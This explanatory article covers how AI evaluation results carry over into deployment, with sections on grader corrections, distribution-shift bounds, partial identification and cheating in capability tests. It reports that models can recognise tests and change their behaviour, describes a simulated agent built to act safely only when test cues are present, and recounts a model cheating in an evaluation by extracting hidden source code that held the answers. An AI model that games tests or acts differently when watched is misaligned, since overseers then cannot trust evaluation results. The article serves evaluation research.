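# Directional bias bounds for carrying AI evaluation results into new deployment settings

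## What does it mean to know which way an evaluation is wrong?

An AI evaluation is a test that a developer, a government institute or an outside researcher runs on an AI system to find out what it can do, or how often it does something it should not. The result is usually a number, such as the share of questions answered correctly or the count of harmful replies per 100,000. People then rely on that number when making decisions about releasing, buying or regulating the system, even though it will be used by other people, for other requests and with other tools. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns in its guide to safety evaluations that many of the metrics are proxies for the risk, and that a model that does well on a test task will not necessarily do well in real use.

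The measured number is therefore off by some amount, usually unknown. Sometimes people have reason to think it is off in a particular direction. If testers collected the nastiest prompts they could find, ordinary users will probably meet fewer failures than the testers did. If testers spent two days trying to get a model to break into a server and failed, an attacker with two months may succeed. A *directional bias* is an error whose sign is known or assumed, whether or not its size is known. Error statistics often give a size without a sign. For instance, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) illustrates an error factor of 1.5 with a true rate of 10 in 100,000 and an estimate of either 15 or 6.67 in 100,000.

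### The quantity wanted and the quantity measured

A system's *evaluation setting* consists of the inputs, tools and conditions present when evaluators test it, and its *deployment setting* consists of those present when people use it. Evaluators want to know a quantity in the deployment setting, such as the share of a chatbot's replies over the next three months that break a given rule, but the quantity they measure comes from the evaluation setting.

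Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, write r_c(X) for the rate at which a model X shows misbehaviour c once it is in use, and r_c(X→Y) for the rate at which X shows it when writing the next reply in conversations that users had with an older model Y. Only r_c(X→Y) is available before release, so it serves as the estimate of r_c(X). The same imperfect grader measures both rates. If it misses a fifth of all violations before release and a fifth after, both rates will be too low even if they agree.

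Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate depends on the procedure for provoking harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol as well as the model, so the rate can change even when the model stays the same. Accuracy scores can also measure different things. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards institute, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the latter need a wider margin of error, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population. Neither kind of accuracy measures performance in deployment, because the wider population still consists of benchmark-like questions.

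### Where the difference comes from

Let M be the measured rate and D the rate in deployment. The difference splits into five parts:

M − D = sampling error + grader error + input error + environment error + recognition error

One way to define each part exactly is to imagine the evaluators fixing their test one defect at a time, and to record how much the rate changes with each fix. These changes must add up to the whole difference.

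They would first run the same test without limit, which removes *sampling error*, the error that comes from which cases happened to be drawn. *Principles and framework for assessing the risk of bias*, a guide for reviews of environmental studies, distinguishes this kind of random error, which a larger sample can reduce, from systematic error, a consistent deviation caused by flaws in a study's design or conduct. The remaining four parts are systematic, so more of the same testing would not change them.

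Next the evaluators would replace their grader with one that makes no mistakes. A *grader* is the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a success or a violation. Its *sensitivity* is the share of true violations it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of acceptable outputs it leaves unflagged. Missed violations lower the measured violation rate, and false alarms raise it.

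Then they would replace the test inputs with the ones that users send. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the evaluation setting and the deployment setting in how often inputs occur or in what the right response to them is. One form of it occurs when deployment includes situations outside the evaluation's *support*, which is the set of situations that the evaluation can reach. Williams and colleagues, for technical reasons, left out conversations with file attachments. If some violation occurs only when a user attaches a file, no number of the remaining conversations would have revealed it.

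The tools and the rest of the environment can also differ from those in real use. A search tool may return stale pages, a code repository may be in the wrong state, or the test may impose a time limit that no real user faces. For tests of capability, the most important error of this kind is the *elicitation gap*, the difference between what a system did under the evaluators' prompts, tools and budget and the most that anyone could make it do. Williams and colleagues separated environment error from input error by experiment. They replayed a released model on its own conversations, so that any difference from its real record had to come from the environment. They then changed the source of the conversations while holding the model and the environment fixed. The two errors sometimes had opposite signs and partly cancelled.

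That leaves any change in behaviour caused by *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. When the same researchers asked a language model to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from every conventional test as evaluations, against 5.38% of real conversations. These figures show that the tests are recognisable, but not whether the tested model acts on that recognition, or in which direction. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that some models can tell tests from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly.

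The split is less clean than the equation implies. A model also recognises a test by its odd inputs and fake tools, so repairing them removes some recognition error too. The size of each part therefore depends on the order of the repairs, though the total does not.

### Intervals, corrections and bounds

People often confuse three kinds of statement about error. One is the *confidence interval*, a range around a measured score that usually covers only sampling error. Ten violations in 100,000 independent trials give a 95% interval of about 4.8 to 18.4 per 100,000, while a thousand violations in ten million trials give about 9.4 to 10.6 per 100,000. If the inputs were unrepresentative, the larger test only produces a narrower range around the wrong number. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about audits of AI systems,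 noting that accounting for sampling uncertainty does not fix a sample from the wrong population or an invalid standard of comparison. In epidemiology, *Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications* argues that analyzing systematic error is most valuable for studies with narrow intervals, because they look like a sufficient basis for policy when only their random error has been quantified.

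A *correction* is a change that someone makes to a measured score to remove an estimated bias. The standard one for grader error goes back to Rogan and Gladen in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models. With violations as the thing to count, it reads

corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

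The formula subtracts the false alarms and scales up for the misses. It needs the grader's sensitivity and specificity, which the test results cannot supply, as *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* stresses for this family of corrections. Usually they come from a smaller set of outputs that humans have also labelled. If the grader is weak, the denominator is close to zero and small errors in sensitivity or specificity become large errors in the result, an instability that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes. If a grader with no false alarms flags nothing, the formula returns zero whether the grader catches 80% of violations or 20%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on graders with low sensitivity, concludes that a reported rate of zero cannot bound the true rate without independent human data.

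A correction yields an estimate, which may still be too high or too low. A *one-sided bound* is a stronger claim that the true deployment value is no higher than a given number (an upper bound) or no lower than it (a lower bound). A bound can be correct and still be far from the truth. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026), which followed sensor systems in two mines, recommends reporting the score on a random split (test data drawn at random from the same pool as the training data) only as a declared upper bound on field performance. In matched comparisons, that score was too high by as much as 0.41. The systems that scored highest on the random split did not reliably score highest in the field, so the bound did not help in choosing between them.

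Every such bound rests on a *bridge assumption*, a premise that links behaviour in the evaluation setting to behaviour in the deployment setting and that the evaluation does not test. For example, a bound might assume that real users provoke violations no more often than the test prompts do. Many bridge assumptions take the form of *monotonicity*, the assumption that an outcome only rises, or only falls, as some condition changes. *Minimal sufficient causation and directed acyclic graphs* (2009), a paper on causal diagrams, gives rules for combining such effects along a chain. An arrow from cause to effect is positive if the effect can only rise with the cause and negative if it can only fall, and the sign of a path is the product of the signs along it. If test-like wording only increases a model's recognition of a test, and recognition only decreases violations, then test-like wording lowers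 the measured violation rate. If recognition makes the model more careful on some tasks and less careful on others, that link has no sign, so the path has no sign either.

### Cautious for which decision?

Evaluators often defend an error by calling it *conservative*, meaning that it errs on the side that makes a decision safer. Whether an error is conservative therefore depends on the decision. If a model's score for finding security holes in software is too high, the error is conservative for a developer deciding whether to release the model to everyone, because a higher score is a reason to add more safeguards against misuse. But a hospital that uses the same score to decide whether to rely on the model to check its own network may stop looking while holes remain. Overstating any protective capability, such as a filter's skill at blocking dangerous requests, is also not conservative for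 a release decision, because it makes release look safer than it is.

An elicitation gap makes a dangerous capability look smaller than it is, which biases a release decision toward too little caution. To address this, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes treating capability results as lower bounds and adding safety margins. A lower bound on a dangerous capability can justify withholding a model, but justifying release requires an upper bound, so the lower bound plus the margin has to serve as one.

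Designers can choose the direction in which an evaluation errs. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses graders built to minimise how often they pass a violating response as harmless. That suits a buyer who wants to avoid unsafe products, but the design aim does not guarantee that every measured violation rate is too high.

Caution also has drawbacks. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, agrees that underestimating a model's capabilities may harm society more than overestimating them, but notes that a regulator who punishes only underestimates gives forecasters a strong reason to exaggerate. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) raises a similar concern about tests "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. This concern applies equally to whole arguments built on pessimistic assumptions.

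### Adding up the signs

Suppose an evaluation finds 10 violations per 100,000 replies, and its grader misses 20% of violations but raises no false alarms. The grader's sensitivity is then 0.8 and its specificity is 1, so the correction gives 10 / 0.8 = 12.5 violations per 100,000 on the test inputs. If the test inputs provoke violations one to two times as often as real inputs do, the deployment rate lies between 12.5 / 2 = 6.25 and 12.5 per 100,000. This range ignores sampling error for now and assumes that the tools match and the model does not react to the test.

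The direction of each error is certain here. The grader makes the measured rate too low, and the inputs make it too high or leave it unchanged. But the sign of the total error is unknown, because the measured rate of 10 lies within the range of possible true rates, 6.25 to 12.5. If the test inputs provoke violations exactly 1.25 times as often as real ones, the errors cancel and the uncorrected 10 is right. Correcting for the grader alone would then give 12.5, which is too high.

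Epidemiologists face this problem when a study has several biases at once. Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, report that analysts commonly examine each bias separately, and argue that this can mislead because the biases may not all run in the same direction. They recommend a single estimate that corrects for all of them, but this requires information about every bias, which may not exist. *On the bias of complete‐ and shifting‐case meta‐regressions with missing covariates*, a statistical paper on pooling studies with missing data, finds that when two biases oppose each other, it will often be impossible to check the size or direction of their sum.

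The sign of the total error is known only if all its parts push the same way, or if the opposing part, at its largest, is smaller than the least the other parts can contribute. Suppose the test inputs provoke violations at most 1.2 times as often as real ones. The deployment rate then lies between 10.4 and 12.5, so the measured 10 is a lower bound. If the limit were 2, the rate could be anywhere from 6.25 to 12.5, and the measured 10 would be neither a lower nor an upper bound.

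When two errors push in opposite directions, we can still get a bound without a limit on one of them if we know the size of the other. In the example, dividing by 0.8 corrects the grader error and raises the rate from 10 to 12.5. The only error left comes from the inputs, which can only inflate the rate, so 12.5 is an upper bound whether the test prompts are twice as provoking as real ones or fifty times. The uncorrected 10 was not a guaranteed upper bound. The bound must also allow for sampling error. If the 10 violations came from a single run of 100,000 replies, the upper end of the 95% interval was 18.4, and dividing that by 0.8 raises the bound to 23.

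The lower end of the range, 6.25, depends on the premise that the grader raises no false alarms. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect grader overstates low rates and understates high ones. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.99%, the error changes direction at about 50 violations per 100,000, well above the rates in this example. If the grader flagged one in every 10,000 acceptable replies, a system that never broke the rule would still receive 10 flags per 100,000, so the true rate could be below 6.25. The upper bound of 12.5 still holds, because false alarms only add to the measured count.

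## What must be assumed before a test result can bound behaviour in deployment?

The upper bound of 12.5 violations per 100,000 in the last example depended on the assumption that users provoke violations no more often than the test prompts do. Liu shows in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* that more thorough testing cannot replace such assumptions as long as a dangerous part of deployment may lie outside the evaluation's support.

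### Two systems, one set of transcripts

An evaluator talks to a system, reads the transcripts and has to decide whether the system's failure rate in deployment is below some limit. Suppose the evaluation cannot reach a set B of deployment situations. Now consider two systems, one that is safe everywhere and a second that behaves identically in every situation the evaluator can reach but fails in B.

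The proof follows a conversation turn by turn. The evaluator's opening message does not depend on which twin is answering. Both twins give each possible reply with the same probability, because the evaluator can reach this situation. The evaluator's next message depends only on the transcript so far, so its distribution is also the same for both twins, and the same reasoning applies to every later turn. Each complete transcript is therefore as likely from one twin as from the other, so both twins pass equally often under any rule for turning transcripts into verdicts. An auditor who passes the safe twin 95% of the time also passes the unsafe one 95% of the time, and running ten times as many tests would not help. If 3% of deployment conversations enter B, the safe twin's true failure rate is 0 and the unsafe twin's is 3%.

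The argument requires the unsafe twin to be possible, so Liu explicitly assumes that the systems under consideration are free to vary outside the support. If a fixed filter outside the model blocks the dangerous action, no such twin exists and the argument fails. The result is therefore mainly a reason to state what else one relies on when drawing conclusions from a test. Liu's candidates include tests with a wider support, structural restrictions on the system and trusted evidence that does not come from behaviour. Without any of these, tests are still useful for debugging and for estimating risk on the kind of inputs they contain.

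More testing does help if B is rare but reachable. When the evaluation enters B with probability ε per episode, Liu shows that reliable detection needs on the order of 1/ε episodes. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives an explicit number. The chance of missing B in all of m random tests is (1 − ε)^m, or roughly e^(−mε), so an evaluator who accepts a probability η of missing it needs about

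m = ln(1/η) / ε

tests. With ε = 1 in 10,000 and η = 5%, that is about 30,000 tests to enter B even once. This matters most when B is rare in testing and common in use. Srivastava's examples are a self-driving car that developers tested on very little snow and sold to someone in a snowy region, and a chatbot that rarely met toxic prompts in testing but has some users who write little else.

Srivastava also works out how wrong an estimate has to be. Suppose the dangerous inputs make up 1 in 10,000 of the test and 10% of deployment. One system never fails and another fails on every dangerous input, so their deployment rates are 0 and 10%. After 1,000 random tests there is a 90% chance that no dangerous input has come up, in which case the evaluator has the same evidence about both systems. An estimate of 5% is then wrong by five percentage points whichever system it is, and any other estimate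 is further off for one of them. The general formula for the worst-case expected error is

expected error ≥ (δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

where δ is the share of dangerous inputs in deployment and L is the gap in failure rate between dangerous inputs and the rest. Here it gives 2.3 percentage points. (The formula is loose, since the argument just given supports about twice that.) After 30,000 tests the guaranteed error falls to about 0.12 points.

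Skilled testers do not draw inputs at random. Srivastava proves a bound for testers who choose each query based on earlier answers, but it is far weaker, at about 0.002 percentage points in this example. In the proof, the dangerous inputs are placed at random, which makes them as rare in deployment as in testing, so it does not show that a clever search would miss a failure that users meet every day.

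### When the missing input is a cue

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies a similar argument to alignment, meaning the rules or aims that a system follows across all situations. Two hypotheses about a system are *normatively indistinguishable* under a test if they predict the same distribution of test results. The probability of any test history is the product of the evaluator's and the system's probabilities at each step, averaged over the cues about the test that the system receives. If two hypotheses give the same value for every factor in this product, no test result can favour either, even if their predictions differ for everything outside the test.

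This argument adds that a system may respond to anything that correlates with testing, such as a stock preamble or a formatting habit. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that must cross a ten-by-ten grid without touching lava. In the 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. In deployment, half the layouts have no guardrails, though the lava is just as deadly. One agent always avoids lava, while another takes the safe path when guardrails are plentiful and a risky shortcut when they are not. Over 100,000 simulated runs per agent and setting, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time in the test and 0.024% in deployment. The second failed slightly less often in the test, at 0.008%, but failed 48.381% of the time in deployment.

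Santos-Grueiro built the agents to behave like this, so the numbers illustrate the theorem but don't measure how often training produces such a system. An accompanying experiment fine-tuned a small language model to switch between two harmless behaviours depending on its instructions. It shows that ordinary training can produce the switch, but not how often it does. The argument also applies to systems that hide nothing, since an agent that merely navigates by the guardrails, and gets lost without them, would pass the same test.

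Such cues are a case of missing inputs. The guardrails are part of what the agent sees, so a layout without them is a different input. The test contained no such layout, so it lies outside the support in Liu's sense. Likewise, if every test conversation opens with a preamble that users' conversations lack, no test input will match one that a user sends, even if testers copy users' questions word for word. The remedies for missing inputs also apply here. Testers can remove the cue from some of the tests, or find a reason to believe that the system ignores it.

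If the cues are weak, the system has little to go on. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between the two settings:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference between the test and deployment in the probability of any set of actions. I is the information that the system's observations carry about which setting it is in, measured with natural logarithms. If I is 0.005, no action can be more than 10 percentage points more likely in deployment than in the test. If the observations reveal the setting perfectly, I is about 0.69 and the limit is 1.18, which rules out nothing because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

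### Bounds from limits on how inputs change

Now for assumptions that restore a bound. Write p_test(x) and p_dep(x) for the share of input x in the test and in deployment, and f(x) for the probability that the system fails on x. Then

M = Σ p_test(x) f(x) and D = Σ p_dep(x) f(x)

where M is the measured rate and D the deployment rate. Using the same f in both sums is itself a bridge assumption, that the system responds to the same input in the same way in both settings. Both bounds below depend on it.

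The *density-ratio bound* assumes that no kind of input is more than r times as common in deployment as in the test. Replacing each p_dep(x) with the larger number r × p_test(x) gives

D ≤ r × M

If the measured failure rate is 0.1% and r = 5, the deployment rate is at most 0.5%. Suppose long conversations make up 2% of the test and 10% of deployment, while short ones fall from 98% to 90%. If all the failures happen in long conversations, these fail 5% of the time (0.1% / 2%), and the deployment rate is 10% × 5% = 0.5%, which equals the bound. If all the failures happen in short conversations, the rate drops to 0.092%. An evaluator who knows only the overall test rate of 0.1% can conclude that the deployment rate is between 0.092% and 0.5%. Sorting inputs into kinds adds a risk, because the long conversations in the test must be like those in deployment. If testers' long conversations are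 about cooking and users' are about medication, the ratio of 5 compares different kinds of conversation, and the bound may not hold.

The *total-variation bound* uses a different measure of change. The total variation distance d is, in the definition Srivastava gives, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of inputs. Since a system can at worst fail on all the inputs that have become more common,

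D ≤ M + d

With M = 0.1% and d = 0.02, the bound is 2.1%. For example, d would be 0.02 if 2% of deployment conversations had file attachments, the test had none, and everything else matched. The system might fail on every conversation with an attachment.

For rare failures, the total-variation bound is usually much looser than the density-ratio bound, because it adds all of d however small M is. But the density-ratio bound fails when the test omits a kind of input that occurs in deployment, because then no finite r exists. An evaluator can combine the two. If the test omits kinds of input that make up a share u of deployment inputs, and every other kind is at most r times as common in deployment as in the test, then D ≤ rM + u. With r = 5 and u = 1%, a measured failure rate of 0.1% implies a deployment failure rate of at most 1.5%.

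The lava grid illustrates both. Half of the deployment layouts lack guardrails, so d is 0.5 if the layouts otherwise match. The bound for the switching agent is then 50.008%, and its actual failure rate was 48.4%. The bound for the safe agent is also about 50%, though its actual rate was 0.024%. No tighter bound is possible, because the two agents produced the same evidence and any valid bound must cover both. If the testers had removed the guardrails from a tenth of the test layouts, r would have been 5. The switching agent would have failed about 9.7% of the tests, giving a bound of 48.4%, and the safe agent's bound would have been well under 1%.

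Before release, the new system has no deployment inputs, so to estimate r and d evaluators must borrow inputs from an older system or guess. Even a complete log of deployment inputs, without verdicts on the replies, can show only whether the inputs have changed, not whether f has. Evaluators can quickly find out that d is large if a classifier can tell test transcripts from real ones, because the gap between its hit rate and its false-alarm rate is a lower limit on d, up to sampling error. The language model that Williams and colleagues used to sort transcripts separated conventional tests from real conversations so well that d must be at least 0.93 for those tests. The total-variation bound then cannot rule out a deployment rate of 93% or more, whatever the test found. A classifier's failure to tell the transcripts apart is weaker evidence that d is small, because a better classifier might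 succeed.

The assumption that f stays the same can fail even when what users type does not change, for instance if a company gives the model new instructions. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that influential benchmarks score a model's outputs under fixed inputs. Such a score does not show whether f stays the same when the model is built into a product.

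Because so much depends on r, d and f, a bound should be stated with its assumptions. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), on the reliability of systems built from several AI agents, defines a certificate as a lower confidence bound on reliability together with its assumptions and its scope, which is the mix of tasks, the model versions and the way the agents connect. The certificate does not cover an upgraded model or a new mix of tasks. Software engineers have long had the same difficulty. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) note that nobody can confirm assumptions about a program's environment until that environment is fixed, and propose monitoring them while the program runs. For the density-ratio bound, this would mean tracking how often each kind of input arrives and withdrawing the bound once any kind's share exceeds r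 times its share of the test, although this would not reveal a change in f.

### Partial identification and monotonicity

Evaluators can give a range when the data and assumptions don't support an exact answer. In *partial identification*, an approach that the economist Charles Manski developed from 1989 onwards, the analyst works out every value of the unknown quantity that is compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. These values form a range that remains even with unlimited data. Adding assumptions narrows the range, so the analyst can see how much each one contributes.

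Suppose the test represents 90% of deployment conversations faithfully and finds a failure rate of 0.1% there, and the remaining 10% are longer than any conversation in the test. If b is the unknown failure rate in those,

D = 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × b

Since b is somewhere between 0 and 100%, D lies between 0.09% and 10.09%. Almost all of that width comes from the untested tenth.

A further assumption is monotonicity, which here means that failures only become more common as conversations get longer. If the longest tested conversations fail 2% of the time, b is at least 2% and D is at least 0.29%. The upper bound does not change, because the failure rate could still rise to 100% in longer conversations. To lower it, evaluators would have to test conversations at least as long as any that users will have. If those fail 2% of the time, b is at most 2% and D is at most 0.29%. So monotonicity lowers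 the upper bound only when testing extends to the harder end of the scale. Where a condition has no natural limit, as with conversation length, the designers can set one. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026), on comparisons such as those between language models, allows experimenters to restrict an unbounded factor to a bounded set, and then limits the claim to that set. A product could enforce such a limit by ending conversations at 200 turns.

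### Bounding the effect of a model that no trial included

Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, apply both ideas to a practical problem. A group of hospitals runs a randomised trial of software that alerts clinicians when a patient may be developing sepsis. By the time the results are in, the developer has updated the model. A new trial would be slow and expensive, so Chen and Oberst ask whether the old one can bound the update's effect on survival.

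The bounds require that the trial assign hospitals to models at random, and that a model affect patients only through its output (alert or no alert) and its performance. Performance matters because clinicians may ignore alerts from a model that is often wrong. The monotonicity assumption is that, for a given patient and output, better performance never makes the outcome worse. One output must also be neutral, meaning that when the model does not alert, clinicians act as they would with no model. Outcomes must have known limits, which for survival are 0 and 1.

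The method then considers each group of patients separately. If the update does not alert on a group, the survival rate is taken from any trial arm that also did not alert on it. If the update does alert, survival under a worse-performing trial model that also alerted on those patients is a lower bound, and survival under a better-performing one that alerted is an upper bound. If no trial model alerted on those patients, the trial data cannot narrow the range, so the bounds are 0 and 1.

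Chen and Oberst tried this on simulated data with four equally large patient groups, numbered from 0 (most likely to fall ill) to 3 (least likely). One trial model alerted only on group 1, another alerted on groups 2 and 3, and a control arm never alerted. Update A alerts on groups 1 to 3, and update B on groups 0 and 1. The table shows the results of applying the method to their survival probabilities, ignoring sampling error.

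| Patient group | Survival under update A | Survival under update B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% (no alert) | 0 to 100% (no trial model alerted) |
| 1 | 94.25% to 100% | 94.25% to 100% |
| 2 | 83.75% to 100% | 30% (no alert) |
| 3 | 73.75% to 100% | 20% (no alert) |
| All patients | 70.4% to 82.5% | 36.1% to 62.5% |
| True value in the simulation | 71.1% | 48.1% |
| Accuracy at predicting disease | 47.5% | 62.5% |

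The best arm of the trial had a survival rate of 56.9%. Even the lower bound on update A's survival rate is higher than that, so a hospital could adopt A without another trial. Update B is more accurate, but its bounds allow a survival rate above or below the best arm's, and its true rate would have been below. B's extra accuracy comes from alerting on group 0, the patients clinicians are already watching, so the alerts save few of them.

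The lower bound can fail if clinicians do not respond to accuracy in the assumed way. They might trust an accurate model so much that they stop checking its alerts and treat patients who do not need treatment. Better performance would then make outcomes worse for the same alert. If the sign of the performance effect is reversed in the simulation, the method reports a lower bound of 64.6% for update A, while the true survival rate is 63.9%. The error is small because the simulated effect is weak and the models' accuracies are close together. With a stronger effect, the reported bound could be well above the true rate. Over-trust could also break the neutrality assumption if clinicians took the absence of an alert from an accurate model as evidence that a patient was not at risk.

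A trial can sometimes show that one of these assumptions is false. Chen and Oberst propose comparing patients on whom two trial models gave the same output. If survival is lower under the better-performing model by more than chance would explain, monotonicity is false. A similar comparison of patients without alerts tests neutrality. This is one reason they recommend trials with several models. But the comparison can detect a violation only if the models agree on some of the patients it affects. In the simulated trial, the models agreed only on patients in group 0, and neither model alerted on them. The performance effect operates only through alerts, so the comparison would have found nothing wrong even if that effect were reversed. Passing the test also doesn't prove that the assumptions hold for an update more accurate than any model in the trial.

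Chen and Oberst prove that the bounds cannot be tightened without further assumptions. For any trial data that fit the assumptions, they construct one possible world in which the new model's value equals the lower bound and another in which it equals the upper bound. These worlds play the same role as Liu's twins. Chen and Oberst call the bounds pessimistic and suggest that it would sometimes be reasonable to assume also that an alert does no direct harm. They note that a single number may summarize performance poorly when a model does well on some patients and badly on others. The bounds extend trial results to a new model but not to a new population, so the new model's patients must resemble those in the trial.

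### Does the evidence settle the decision?

A wide range may be good enough. If a developer will release a system whenever its failure rate is below 1%, an upper bound of 0.5% is enough to decide on release, even if the true rate is much lower. If the limit is 0.3%, that bound is not enough, because the true rate could be on either side of the limit.

*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) turns this into a test of the benchmark itself. It sorts all candidates (models, materials, chemical compounds) into groups with identical reported evidence. If the right action is the same for every candidate in a group, the evidence determines the action for that group. If some should be released and others rejected, the group is mixed, and no rule that uses only this evidence can be right about all of them. The benchmark is complete for a decision when some function φ exists such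 that D(s) = φ(E(s)) for every candidate s, where E(s) is the evidence on s and D(s) here is the right action. Liu's safe and unsafe twins form a mixed group. Recalculating the score or improving its error bar cannot separate them, because anything computed from the same evidence is the same for both.

In one of their synthetic experiments, Mansouri and Arai built prediction intervals that were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. The intervals contained it 94.98% of the time for the quantity that the benchmark measured, but only 10.07% of the time for a related quantity that mattered in deployment. In the hardest version, the evidence was enough to decide on only 45.4% of candidates, even with no benchmark error. Intervals that allowed for the unmeasured part of the deployment quantity contained the true value 94.91% of the time, but they required a known limit on the size of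 that part, which is again a bridge assumption.

They also audited public data, mostly from chemistry and materials science. In Tox21, a collection of toxicity tests, they asked whether the results of seven tests of one kind determine the result of another, a test for cell stress. Among groups of compounds with identical results on the seven tests, 97.9% had mixed results on the stress test, but a single odd compound is enough to make a group mixed. Choosing the more common answer in each group gave wrong decisions on only 1.19% of compounds. This error rate is low mostly because toxic results are rare. The best possible rule based on the seven tests would still make 85% as many errors as a rule that ignored them and always gave the more common answer.

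The proposed remedy is to decide only where the evidence is clear and to measure the missing quantity everywhere else. With this rule, the share of wrong decisions in Tox21 fell from 1.19% to 0.027%. In JARVIS, a materials database, it started at 20.3% and fell to 0.128%. Little of the improvement came from better use of the existing evidence, since the rule decided only 0.66% of the compounds and 2.46% of the materials without new measurements. Measuring was worthwhile in JARVIS if one measurement cost less than about a fifth as much as a wrong decision, and in Tox21 only if it cost less than about 1.2% as much.

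For an AI system, the missing measurement is often behaviour in deployment, which nobody can observe before release. The audit has the same limitation, because finding mixed groups requires knowing the right action for many past candidates. A developer might run the audit on earlier models to see whether those with similar test scores behaved similarly in deployment.

### Testing whether a direction carries over

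Some decisions require knowing only the sign of an effect. A developer who has trained a model to give fewer harmful replies may want to know whether the training will help at all in a new setting, and leave the size of the benefit for later. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, distinguish these aims for experiments in political science. Carrying over the size of an effect requires strong assumptions about how the new setting differs, while weaker ones are enough to carry over its sign. They consider four ways a study can differ from its target: the people, the treatment, the outcome measured and the context.

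Their method relies on deliberately varying an experiment, and researchers often run several versions anyway. In one of their examples, the political scientist Martin Bisgaard ran four survey experiments across the United States and Denmark to study how partisans assign credit and blame for economic news. For each version, the analyst tests the hypothesis that the effect does not have the predicted sign. This gives a p-value, the probability of data at least this favourable to the prediction if that hypothesis were true. The analyst then combines the p-values in a *partial conjunction test* to assess in how many versions the predicted sign holds.

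Suppose the developer measures the effect of the safety training in four conditions (English chat, other languages, long conversations and tool use) and obtains p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.03, in increasing order. To test the claim that the training helps in at least k of the K conditions, the simplest form of the test multiplies the k-th smallest p-value by K − k + 1. For at least three of the four, the result is 0.012 × 2 = 0.024. The factor of 2 is needed because, if the training helped in only two conditions, three small p-values would have to include one from a condition where it did not help, and either of the two such conditions could have produced it by chance. For all four, the result is 0.03 × 1 = 0.03, so at the usual 5% level the developer can claim that the training helps in every tested condition. Had the largest p-value been 0.2, the developer could have claimed only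 that it helps in at least three.

This is stricter than averaging the four results, where a large benefit in English chat could hide some harm in tool use. But it still covers only the four tested conditions. To extend it to a fifth, the developer must assume that the effect there lies between the smallest and largest of the four effects. Under that assumption, if all four effects are positive, the fifth is too. The assumption is plausible for a fifth language that resembles the tested ones, but much less plausible for an agent that works unsupervised for a week when the longest test lasted an hour.

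## Which way do graders, audits and disputed results bias a score?

Bounds on how far inputs can change start from a measured rate, which depends on how each run was scored. Scoring errors would remain even if the test matched deployment exactly. The scoring rule determines the direction of some of these errors, but the direction of others is known only under assumptions about the grader.

### When the model cheats

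METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into a scoring problem in June 2026 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI. METR's usual measure is the *50% time horizon*, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. It is the length of task, in the time that human experts need, at which a model succeeds half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled professionals on most of its tasks, runs the model six times on each task, and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time t rises:

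chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(b log t − a))

The curve crosses 50% where log t = a/b, and that value of t is the time horizon. In January 2026 METR enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228.

METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The model's estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours) when METR counted cheating as failure, which is its standard rule. The estimate rose to 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when METR discarded the runs with cheating, and to over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success.

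For example, suppose a model attempts ten tasks of about the same length. It solves two honestly, fails four honestly and cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 60% if it counts as success. If cheating had been impossible, the model might have solved anywhere from none to all of the four it cheated on, so its honest success rate lies between 20% and 60%. This is partial identification again, with disputed runs instead of untested conversations.

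Discarding the disputed runs gives two successes in six, or 33%. That figure is right if the model would have solved the tasks it cheated on as often as it solved the others. It is too high if the model cheats mostly when it is stuck, and too low if it takes shortcuts even on tasks it could have solved.

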